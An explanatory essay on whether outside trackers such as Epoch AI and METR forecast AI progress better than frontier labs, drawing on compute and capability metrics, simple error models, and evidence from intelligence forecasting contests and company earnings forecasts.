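# Can outside forecasting organisations track AI progress better than the frontier labs?

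## The claim, and what it would mean for an outsider to do better

AI forecasting means estimating how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving and what effects they will have. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable models. They know their own systems in detail and publish part of what they know. Outside research organisations such as Epoch AI and METR measure and extrapolate trends across the whole field, mostly from public evidence. Governments, investors and the public have to rely on other people's estimates, so it matters whether outside organisations can track AI progress better than the labs.

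In an October 2024 interview for *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an episode of the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Daniel Filan asked Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, whether Epoch was better placed than the AI companies to work out AI trends. Filan had in mind Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. He recalled that people who worked at forecasting geopolitical events did either about as well as intelligence analysts with classified material or better, but he couldn't remember which. Sevilla agreed "to some extent" that Epoch was better placed. He said that Epoch was looking at the forest and the companies only at the trees, though he would love to have more detail about the trees.

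Filan and Sevilla gave different reasons. Filan reads Tetlock as saying that accuracy comes mostly from actually trying to be accurate. Sevilla's reply was about what an organisation's position allows it to see. An outsider could have the wide view and still forecast carelessly, and a lab could hire careful forecasters.

Less than five minutes earlier, Filan had asked whether Epoch's research might speed up AI by helping companies build better systems. Sevilla said that it might to an extent, but that companies already know much of what Epoch works out. This is in tension with his later answer. If companies do know this much, the outsiders' advantage would have to come from combining findings rather than from the individual findings, either because each company knows only its own part or because Epoch combines them more carefully. However, Sevilla offered the remark as reassurance about speeding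 up AI and gave no examples, so it is weak evidence of how much the labs know.

### Who is inside and who is outside

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects and analyses data on AI and publishes the results. Sevilla explained in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it does this because, by default, a few people close to the technology hold most of the information and everyone else gets a limited and delayed view. Its databases cover more than 3,200 machine-learning systems since 1950, as well as chip sales, company finances and data centres, which its staff track through satellite images and permit records. Its audience includes policymakers. Sevilla told Filan that he suspected, but did not know, that US officials had looked at Epoch's data when choosing the training size above which an executive order imposed extra requirements.

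METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, and studies whether their developers might lose control of them. The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit that writes scenarios (*AI 2027*, *AI 2040*) and maintains an interactive model of AI's future. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, studies forecasting itself and gathers other people's predictions about AI, for instance through the three-year expert survey it announced in *Introducing LEAP*.

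Generalist forecasters are a separate group. They answer questions about elections, epidemics and AI, and those with the best accuracy records are called superforecasters. A superforecaster who has never studied a training run and an Epoch analyst who has never entered a forecasting tournament are both outsiders, but a good record for one is little evidence that the other is accurate.

The labs build the models and publish system cards for many of them, which report the model's capabilities and the results of safety tests. They also employ people who track trends. OpenAI published an analysis of computing trends in 2018, before Epoch existed. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) used an "internal fork" of Epoch's capability index that adds results from Anthropic's private tests, so in this case the lab had the outsiders' method and more data. Anthropic released the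 fork only as a plot, so a statistical consultant had to extract the values from it for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

Outside forecasting organisations are independent of the labs only to a degree, because the two share people and money. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, earlier worked at OpenAI and worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws for forecasting progress, according to her biography, METR's *Beth Barnes*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, did scenario planning at OpenAI. METR takes no funding from AI companies but makes heavy use of free model access from them. Epoch is funded mainly by donations, but Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test. It owns them and can see all the problems and solutions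 except for a set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Google DeepMind funded the research behind Epoch's capability index, and its researchers took part, as noted in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Outsiders also learned some of what they know about how labs work while employed there.

### What the trackers measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

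Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, and Sevilla put it at about threefold a year for language models. At that rate, a result that takes 9×10²⁴ FLOP today would take 3×10²⁴ in a year and 10²⁴ in two. As an example, he cited the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had just trained an equivalent of GPT-2 for about $700 and estimated that the original had cost about $100,000 to train in 2019. That is a 2.7-fold fall in cost each year, although some of the saving must have come from cheaper hardware.

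A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Because the formula covers both quantities, it also gives the best balance between them for a given budget. Under the law known as Chinchilla, a developer should use about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a token being roughly four-fifths of a word. Filan and Sevilla worked through a case aloud. If the indexed web holds 400 trillion tokens, it can feed a model of 20 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

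6 × (4×10¹⁴) × (2×10¹³) ≈ 5×10²⁸ FLOP,

or about a hundred times the figure for Grok 4.

Forecasters need a measure of AI capability as well as of compute. METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* distinguishes this measure of task difficulty from the model's running time. The model may finish those two-hour tasks in ten minutes. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a model with a two-hour horizon may not do as well on two-hour legal tasks.

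The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single score. A single benchmark is of little use over a long period, because models eventually get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. The paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying statistical model, which places AI systems and tests on a common scale. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a model's expected score on it follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. The fit uses no information about dates or compute, so any steady rise over time comes from the benchmark results.

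ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between those two models would correspond to about four doublings, or a time horizon 16 times as long. The index overstates what a model can do if the developer has tuned it to do well on popular benchmarks.

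Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured growth rate. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). If the best score is 150 now, extrapolation predicts 164 a year later. The prediction will be wrong if there is a trend break, a lasting change in the growth rate that earlier data did not show. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one such break to April 2024, when growth in the best score accelerated by 90%. Forecasts that continued the earlier trend would have been too low, by a larger amount each month.

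### What each side can see

Sevilla told Filan that frontier labs had become more reluctant to share details of their models, so Epoch had to rely on leaks, rumours and performance comparisons. He thought that the models inside companies might be two or even four times larger than the released ones. Some outsiders do get early access. METR was among the evaluators who tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before release, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. However, in June 2025 Epoch was still undecided about pre-release testing, because confidentiality agreements might stop it from sharing what it learned.

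Spending and data centres are harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Publications* for November 2026 includes reports and estimates of both. One is that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of the year. Another is that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

| | Frontier lab | Outside tracker |
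|---|---|---|
| The lab's own unreleased models | Full view, during and after training | Early access to some models, on the lab's terms |
| Rivals' models | Released versions, leaks and rumours | Released versions, leaks and rumours; early access to some |
| Spending and data centres | Exact figures for itself, estimates for rivals | Estimates for all companies |
| Failed experiments | Its own | Almost none, apart from what labs publish or former staff remember |

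A lab can also read whatever the trackers publish. Outsiders see little that a lab could not also see, except when they have confidential access to several companies at once, as METR has had.

### Four versions of the claim

Judging whether outsiders forecast better than the labs requires a score. For yes-or-no questions, the usual one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 on that question if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing can get 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. For a quantity such as training compute, a more natural measure is how many times too high or too low the estimate was. Either way, a fair comparison needs forecasts from both sides on the same question at the same date, and a lab may never publish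 the forecast it uses for planning.

Sevilla's answer could mean any of four things, and an outsider might succeed at one and fail at another.

One way an outsider could do better is by *nowcasting the whole field*, which means estimating its present state without being able to observe it directly. Epoch estimated that training Google's Gemini Ultra took about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and Sevilla allowed that this might be wrong by a factor of five. Google knew the true figure, so an outsider could not do better on that model. But to list every company's largest training run, Google would have had to guess at its rivals' figures much as Epoch did.

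*Forecasting the whole field* means predicting how capable the best models will be in a year or two, whoever builds them. While a trend holds, anyone with the data can extend it. Predicting a break in the trend is harder, and a lab may see signs of one earlier than outsiders do. OpenAI's staff, for example, had seen reasoning models before anyone outside could measure one, though they would still have had to judge whether the new method would change the pace of the whole field.

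In *forecasting one lab's next model*, that lab should have the advantage because its staff can watch the training run. Sevilla's argument about the forest and the trees does not really cover this case. The lab's advantage is still worth testing, because if lab staff could not beat outsiders even here, inside information would be of very little use.

The last is *forecasting effects on the world*, such as how much work AI will take over. A capability score is a poor guide to this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. There is also no agreed theory of which tasks AI can automate. Sevilla told Filan that a review by his colleague David Owen had found that the existing studies of this question all disagree with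 one another.

Neither side has an obvious head start in tracking AI's effect on most of the economy, but the labs have one in tracking its effect on AI research, which happens inside them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only direct evidence from within AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how far AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic has some interest in saying so, since it holds such evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, takes a similar view from outside the labs. It says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that those releases are patchy.

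## Why broad data could beat inside detail, and why it might not

The strongest objection to Sevilla's claim is that a lab's staff can read everything Epoch AI and METR publish, and also know things about their own models that nobody outside knows. Extra evidence may mislead a forecaster on one question, but an ideal forecaster, who gives it the right weight, never does worse on average for having it, because they can always set it aside and give the same forecast as before.

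Lab staff can see public data too. So unless outsiders have evidence that the labs lack, as METR may through its confidential access, anyone arguing that outsiders track AI progress better has to explain why lab staff would use public data badly. They might give it too little attention, trust secret information too much, share their colleagues' mistakes, or have something to gain from a particular forecast.

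### An illustration with several labs

A simple model with invented numbers shows how badly they would have to use it. Suppose each lab's progress over a year, in points on a scale like the ECI, equals a common trend plus the lab's own deviation. The deviations are independent and have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 4 points.

An insider who knows one lab's progress exactly, and takes it as a guide to the whole field, misjudges the common trend by 4 points. An outsider sees n labs but measures each with an extra error of 6 points. The real errors, in compute estimates for example, depend on how much each lab discloses. For a single lab the outsider's squared error is 4² + 6² = 52, far worse than the insider's 16. Averaging over n labs divides the 52 by n, because independent errors partly cancel, so the typical error is

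√((16 + 36)/n).

This comes to 4.2 points for three labs and 3.2 for five. The outsider needs at least four labs to beat the insider.

However, the insider can read the outsider's figures. Suppose there are five labs, and the insider gives 45% of the weight to their own lab's exact result and spreads the rest over the outsider's measurements of the other four. The insider is then off by only 2.7 points. Overweighting their own lab would make the insider less accurate than the outsider only if that lab got more than about 78% of the weight.

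| Typical error, in points | Common trend, three labs | Common trend, five labs | One lab's own progress, five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider who looks only at their own lab | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Outsider | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Insider who also uses the outsider's data well | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0 |

The last column shows why the insider still predicts their own lab's next model better. The outsider can combine the measurement of that lab with the average for all five, but even the best weighting leaves an error of 4 points, while the insider knows the figure. This gives the insider an advantage if the next model continues the lab's own pace, and any new surprise adds equally to both sides' errors.

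Averaging fails when all the labs hide the same thing. Suppose each has an unreleased method worth 5 points. Every measurement is then 5 points too low, and so is the average, however many labs the outsider watches. With five labs, the outsider's typical error rises from 3.2 points to about 6, while the insider's stays at 4 because they can see the method in their own lab. Sevilla guessed that companies had models two or even four times larger than the released ones. If that were true of every company, it would be an example of this problem.

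The outsider's advantage also depends on the labs differing from each other. If they copied each other's methods quickly, the typical deviation might be 2 points, and any one lab would be a good guide to the rest. The insider would then be off by 2 points, and an outsider with data on five labs by 2.8.

### Inside and outside views

An expert can know the relevant evidence and not use it. *Beware the 'inside view'* describes a team that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven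 to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Yet his own written estimate had been in line with everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the team's original approach the inside view. It starts from the details of the case, such as the plan and the progress so far. The outside view uses the record of similar cases, called a reference class, as a baseline. The forecaster then adjusts the baseline for what is special about the case. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that the inside view produces overly optimistic forecasts because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

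Fox's case answers the objection in principle, because he knew more than anyone else on the team and his forecast was no better. But he produced the base rate as soon as someone asked for it, so a lab could presumably fix the same fault by asking its own staff for base rates. The case is also a single anecdote, and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the outside-view forecast a fluke.

An outside organisation does not necessarily take the outside view. It can write a detailed scenario, and a lab can consult the record of past technologies. Daniel Kokotajlo, now the head of the AI Futures Project, complained in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people had stretched the term to cover too many methods. His list includes reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to crowds, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrust of anything that sounds strange. He guessed that only about 20%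 of uses involved a reference class. He worried that the good evidence for reference classes led people to give the other methods undeserved credit. He wanted people to drop the term and name the method they were using.

Kokotajlo lists trend extrapolation under the outside view, but also under the inside view when it comes with an argument for why that trend is the right one to extend. It is Epoch's main method. Extending AI's own recent growth is different from asking how similar technologies turned out, so Kahneman's story gives Epoch's forecasts little direct support. Some readers of *Taboo “Outside View”* thought Kokotajlo went too far, and one still found it useful to call reasoning from patterns "outside" and reasoning about mechanisms "inside". Epoch's trends count as outside in this looser sense, but a lab can look at the same patterns.

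### Why lab staff might neglect public data

The best evidence that companies pay too little attention to the wider picture comes from ordinary firms. Born, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Firm Expectations and News*, used surveys in which German and Italian firms forecast their own production or prices. The German survey covers about 1,500 firms a month over more than 15 years, according to *Island illusion*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU. They tested whether news a firm already had when it made a forecast could predict the forecast's error, which it shouldn't if the firm had used the news properly. They found that firms reacted too strongly to news about themselves and too weakly to news about the economy as a whole. The survey answers were confidential, so it is unlikely that firms slanted them to impress anyone.

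This can be rational. In *Optimal Sticky Prices under Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2009) model firms that can process only a limited amount of information. A firm does best to pay more attention to its own conditions than to the wider economy when its own conditions vary more or matter more to the firm. An AI lab whose results depend mainly on its own next training run might do the same.

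There are two problems with carrying this over to AI. First, the surveyed firms were forecasting their own results, whereas Sevilla's claim is mainly about the whole field. Born and colleagues cite earlier work in which firms' expectations for the whole economy were close to those of professional forecasters. By analogy, a lab might misjudge how the field will affect its own results and still forecast the field about as well as Epoch does. Second, a large lab can pay a few people to watch the field full time, and Anthropic's private version of Epoch's capability index suggests that at least one lab does something close to this.

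Secrecy could distort judgment even among people who do read the public data, because people tend to treat information as better when it is secret. This tendency is called the secrecy heuristic. In a comment on *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), a reader quoted a white paper he had co-written on forecasting in intelligence agencies. It cites experiments by Travers and colleagues in which people gave secret information more weight than public information and judged it to be of higher quality. According to the white paper, this may make forecasts less accurate in some cases. The effect would have to be strong for a lab to fall behind, as the 78% in the illustration suggests, and the experiments as described there don't show how much the bias reduces accuracy.

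In their post, Technicalities and colleagues also give a reason to expect the opposite. They suggest that in a complex field such as machine learning, forecasters may need real expertise to predict things like scaling laws. This counts against generalist forecasters more than against Epoch or METR, whose staff have technical expertise, though labs have plenty of it too.

Colleagues who have seen the same results and talk every day are also likely to make the same mistakes, and averaging their forecasts can't remove an error they all share. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) lists common information and herding among the sources of bias in expert opinion. It is unclear how far this applies to AI labs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, finds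 that people in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. Outside trackers are also a small community that has drawn staff from the labs, so they may share beliefs of their own.

Incentives can spoil a lab's published forecast without spoiling its private one. In *Delusions of Success*, a comment on an article by Lovallo and Kahneman, Flyvbjerg (2013) argued that they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started as a source of bias. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three, though they don't establish whether vested interest was the cause. A lab raising money has a similar reason to promise fast progress, and a lab that fears regulation has a reason to promise slow progress or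 little danger. The staff who plan the lab's computing needs may work from a better forecast that nobody outside sees.

This distinction hardly matters to governments and the public, who can use only what someone publishes. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But they think the labs are best placed to track how far AI is automating AI research, and that outsiders working from indirect signals would be "far less reliable".

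### How the error grows with the forecast horizon

Forecasters must extend the common trend as well as measure it, and Farmer and Lafond worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They used the record of 53 technologies to judge how far to trust a trend in any one of them, which is closer to Kahneman's outside view than a single extrapolation is.

They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks do not cancel out later, since each year starts from wherever the last one ended. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. Two things then go wrong. The new shocks add up to a variance (squared typical error) of K²τ. The estimate of the drift is off as well, with a variance of K²/m, and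 because the forecaster repeats this mistake every year, it contributes K²τ²/m. The total is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

With m = 5, which takes six years of data, the variance is 1.2K² one year ahead and 10K² five years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 2.9 times as large at five years as at one. If the forecaster must also estimate K from the same five changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 here, so both figures double and their ratio stays the same.

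The size of a typical forecast error depends on K. Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.15 for solar panels, so with m = 5 a typical forecast would be off by a factor of about 1.2 after one year and 1.6 after five. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, has a K of 0.83, which gives factors of about 2.5 and 14. Technologies that improve faster tend to be less predictable. Sevilla estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls threefold a year. That would make algorithmic progress faster than progress in DNA sequencing, so similarly large errors seem possible, though this is a guess based on other technologies.

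They tested the formula by making over 6,000 forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at each date, and comparing them with what happened. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A version of the model in which neighbouring years' changes resemble each other fitted much better. The test may also make trend forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they are, because it covered only the 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record and left out 13 others. The data included some trend breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

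The result supports trackers in one respect, because it shows that a forecaster can do reasonably well without knowing what is happening inside a technology. But it gives outsiders no advantage over the labs, which can extend the same public series. Watching more labs doesn't help much either. It reduces measurement error, but m is the number of years, and five labs observed for five years do not provide 25 years of data on the common trend, because a shock to the whole field affects all five at once.

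Inside knowledge slightly shortens the period the labs have to forecast. If it gives them 2.5 months of foresight, as one estimate suggests, the formula with m = 5 implies that a typical one-year forecast error would fall by about 13% and a five-year error by about 3%. Any advantage the labs get from seeing their own results early should therefore be largest for forecasts of the next year or so and small for five-year forecasts.

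## Outsiders against insiders in intelligence, company earnings and technology costs

Filan's question to Sevilla was based on a half-remembered contest between outside forecasters and intelligence analysts with classified material. Researchers have compared the accuracy of those two groups, of stock analysts and company managers, and of simple trend models and energy experts. None of these fields is quite like AI, but all three have forecasts from both sides on the same questions, which AI mostly lacks.

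### Intelligence analysts and the Good Judgment Project

The claim that outsiders forecast better than intelligence analysts goes back to *More Chatter Than Needed*, a 2013 Washington Post column in which David Ignatius criticised the US National Security Agency for collecting more data than it could use well. He wrote that the top forecasters in a government-funded project had performed about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst who could read intercepts and other secret data. His source was an unnamed participant in the project.

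The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, was one of five teams in a forecasting competition run in the early 2010s by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The project recruited thousands of members of the public, trained them to use base rates and avoid common biases, and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with good records.

Meanwhile, intelligence analysts were making forecasts on their own prediction market, which ran on a classified network. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 sells for 60 cents, the price implies a chance of about 60%. The analysts traded with points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the market gathered about 190,000 forecasts from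 4,300 people. Its funding ended in 2020.

Seth Goldstein, who managed the competition for IARPA, and his colleagues compared the project with the analysts' market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. In their unpublished paper, the project's best method had an average Brier score, a measure of error, of about 0.15. That was 34.7% lower than the market's score of about 0.23.

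Ignatius can't have been reporting this result, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point this out in a post for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and suggest he may have seen figures from the year before. Even so, people have often cited Goldstein's paper as the source of the 30%.

The winning method, All Surveys Logit, took recent forecasts from selected participants and gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and more promising results on psychological tests. It then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The usual reason for doing this is that each person has only part of the evidence, so an average of their answers tends to be too cautious. For example, a formula that squares the odds would turn a weighted forecast of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) into 84% (odds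 of 49 to 9).

Technicalities and colleagues note that Goldstein's team tried about twenty ways of combining the outsiders' forecasts and compared the most accurate one with the analysts' market. Choosing the method afterwards probably exaggerated the outsiders' accuracy only a little, since several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it. The bigger problem is that a formula combined the outsiders' forecasts, while the analysts' forecasts were combined through a market. The project also ran a prediction market for its outside forecasters, which did only about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of the outsiders' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The outsiders therefore did worse than the analysts, about as well, or a third better, depending on how their forecasts were combined.

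AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a remark that fits this. Someone on the project's side put the project's margin over the analysts' market at 25 or 30%, and said that superforecasters beat its own public market by about the same margin. That would make the two markets roughly equal.

The scoring may have helped the outsiders too. Goldstein's team averaged each question's Brier score over the days it was open. This can reward exaggeration on questions about whether something will happen by a certain date, because such a question closes as soon as the event happens. Take an extreme case, in which an event has a 10% chance of happening tomorrow and will otherwise never happen, and the question can stay open for 100 days. If the event happens, today's forecast is the whole score. If it doesn't, today's forecast is only a hundredth of it.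 A forecaster who says p today should expect that answer to add

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p²/100

to the score. This is smallest when p is about 0.92, even though the true chance is 0.1. The project rewarded the people it surveyed on this score, while both markets used a different rule, so the surveyed forecasters may have learned to aim at the measure that Goldstein's team later used. Technicalities and colleagues raise the problem but don't estimate its size. It can't have been decisive by itself, because the plain average came from people with the same incentive and still lost to the analysts.

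#### What the result says about superforecasters

Ignatius's phrase "top forecasters" encouraged the belief that superforecasters had beaten the analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that Goldstein's data can't show this. All Surveys Logit combined the forecasts of superforecasters and regular forecasters, and nobody tested a pool of superforecasters alone.

The comparison between superforecasters and the analysts' market is indirect. All Surveys Logit beat the analysts' market by 34.7% in one year. The following year, the project ran a market for superforecasters only, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit on the same questions. Superforecasters might well have beaten the analysts' market too. This argument is reasonable but loose, because the two comparisons used different questions and finding no significant difference between two methods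 doesn't show that they are equally good. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the answer.

If the argument is right, however, a market of carefully chosen people would have matched the best formula. The analysts' market may then have been weak more because any analyst could join than because it was a market, which complicates the critics' explanation.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to secrets or formulas. For example, the project gave its forecasters a $150 gift card for a year's work. It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting on their own subjects. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the post by technicalities and colleagues, pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a game or a break from work.

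The comparison lacks a poll of analysts whose forecasts are combined using the same formula as the outsiders' poll. Technicalities and colleagues expect that such a poll would have narrowed the gap, which seems likely. On current evidence, the outsiders did about as well as the analysts when both used a market. They did better when the project also weighted and sharpened their forecasts, which an intelligence agency or an AI lab could do with its own staff's forecasts.

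Even the "about as well" result is for generalist forecasters, and few other results are like it. Technicalities and colleagues found only one study that compared a crowd of generalists with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, and the generalists' advantage was about 3%. Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is weaker support than its reputation suggests, because the "dilettantes" who kept up with the experts in its main experiment were themselves experts with doctorates, forecasting outside their own areas.

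### Expert reports against a market with the same secrets

Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the analysts' market with the reports that analysts write for policymakers. They drew 99 questions from 41 reports, each written jointly by leading experts from several agencies. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of percentages, so they asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and say what probabilities they implied. Most questions had only two or three readers.

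The market's probabilities were off by 0.302 on average, and the probabilities the readers inferred from the reports were off by 0.416. Someone who said 50% every time would be off by 0.5. Market participants had seen news that came out after the reports, but this explains little of the gap. When the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for events since publication, the average error fell only to 0.394.

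Both sides had access to classified material, so the study can't show how much that access helps. It tests whether insiders do better when they pool their forecasts in a market than when they agree on a written text.

Even that result is disputed. The five readers had also made their own forecasts before they opened the reports. The commentary *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) found that those early forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, although the readers had made them alone.

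| Forecasts | Average error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' prediction market | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Reports, as the readers understood them | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Reports, adjusted by the readers for later events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.371 | 0.194 |

Whether the readers tied with the market depends on the measure. Their own forecasts did as well as the market on the Brier score but worse on average error, the measure Stastny and Lehner reported. The Brier score squares errors, which penalises large misses more heavily, so the market may have been closer on most questions and badly wrong on a few.

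Mandel also suspected that the readers had read their own opinions into the reports, because their own forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with their interpretations of the reports. Lehner and Stastny replied that any two forecasts of the same events will be correlated. They compared each reader's own forecasts with other readers' interpretations, which that reader's opinions couldn't have biased, and still found an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. They concluded that bias accounted for roughly 12% of the variation in the interpretations. This answers much of the complaint about bias, but it doesn't explain why five people working alone came so close to a market with several hundred regular participants. Until someone explains this, the study is weak evidence that pooling made the market better than the reports.

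The reports were more useful than the forecasts in them. After reading the reports, the readers revised their own forecasts and reached a Brier score of 0.150, better than the market's, though the difference could be due to chance. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the conclusion they saw in the report, and in 32 of these the new forecast was more accurate. The readers seem to have learned from the experts' account of the causes while rejecting their prediction. An outside tracker could likewise use a lab's system card as good evidence about the model without relying on it to predict what comes next.

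An organisation may also have a good forecast and ignore it. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why agencies had made so little use of the analysts' market and of the Good Judgment Project's methods. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. The interviewees' answers pointed to bureaucratic politics in 60% of cases, a lack of interest in probabilities in 56%, and ignorance of the methods' accuracy in 48%. An AI lab might neglect its own best forecasters for similar reasons, although it has more to lose because it spends billions of dollars based on its expectations.

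The intelligence results apply only partly to AI. Intelligence analysts study other people's decisions, and even a good intercept reveals only some of what a foreign government will do. Staff at an AI lab are more like members of that government, since they choose what to train and see the results as they come in. Their private information about their own next model should therefore be more useful than an analyst's secret intelligence. The questions also differ. Forecasters can't predict whether two militias will clash before January by extending a steady growth rate, so success on such questions is little evidence about how well Epoch AI's trend extrapolation works.

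### Company earnings

Company managers are a better match for the labs, because they forecast results they help to produce. Stock analysts forecast the same results from outside and usually follow several companies in an industry, much as Epoch follows several labs. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared the two groups' forecasts of annual earnings per share, which is a company's profit divided by its number of shares.

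Analysts were more accurate than managers when a company's fortunes moved with the wider economy, for instance with gross domestic product or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when the result depended on management decisions that outsiders could not easily anticipate. This was the case when a company had unusually large inventories or spare capacity, or was making a loss.

The analysts' win is the more surprising result. Managers can read economic forecasts as easily as analysts can, and they know their own company better. If extra information never hurts an ideal forecaster, managers should not have lost anywhere. Either they made poor use of public information or they published forecasts that differed from what they believed. Managers have reasons to slant a public forecast, since it moves the share price. However, the firms that Born and colleagues studied neglected economic news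 even in confidential surveys, so neglect is probably at least part of the explanation. Lab staff could make the same mistake.

AI is a single industry, so the industry-level result from Hutton and colleagues is the closest match to Sevilla's claim. They found that analysts, despite their reputation as industry specialists, were about as good as managers at forecasting companies whose revenues or earnings moved with those of their industry. If AI labs are like these companies, an outside tracker should predict the progress that all labs share about as well as a lab does, but no better. That would still be an achievement for people who can't see inside the labs.

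Later work is more favourable to outsiders. *When Micro Firms Speak Macro* (Holstead, Kalay and Sadka, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Ali and colleagues, which found that analysts tended to beat managers in industries more sensitive to outside shocks. AI might be such an industry, since every lab depends on the supply of chips, electricity and investors' money. But most surprises in AI might equally come from the labs' own research, in which case the finding would not apply.

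Holstead and colleagues also mention a result that bears on Sevilla's remark about the forest and the trees. Darrough and Russell (2002) found that analysts' forecasts of a whole stock index were more accurate than the sum of analysts' forecasts for the individual companies, even though the company forecasts contained more detail. If the same holds for AI, a direct forecast of the best capability score in a year's time could be more accurate than one built from separate guesses about what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will release. A lab can make the direct forecast too, but its staff may be more tempted than outsiders to start from the model they know.

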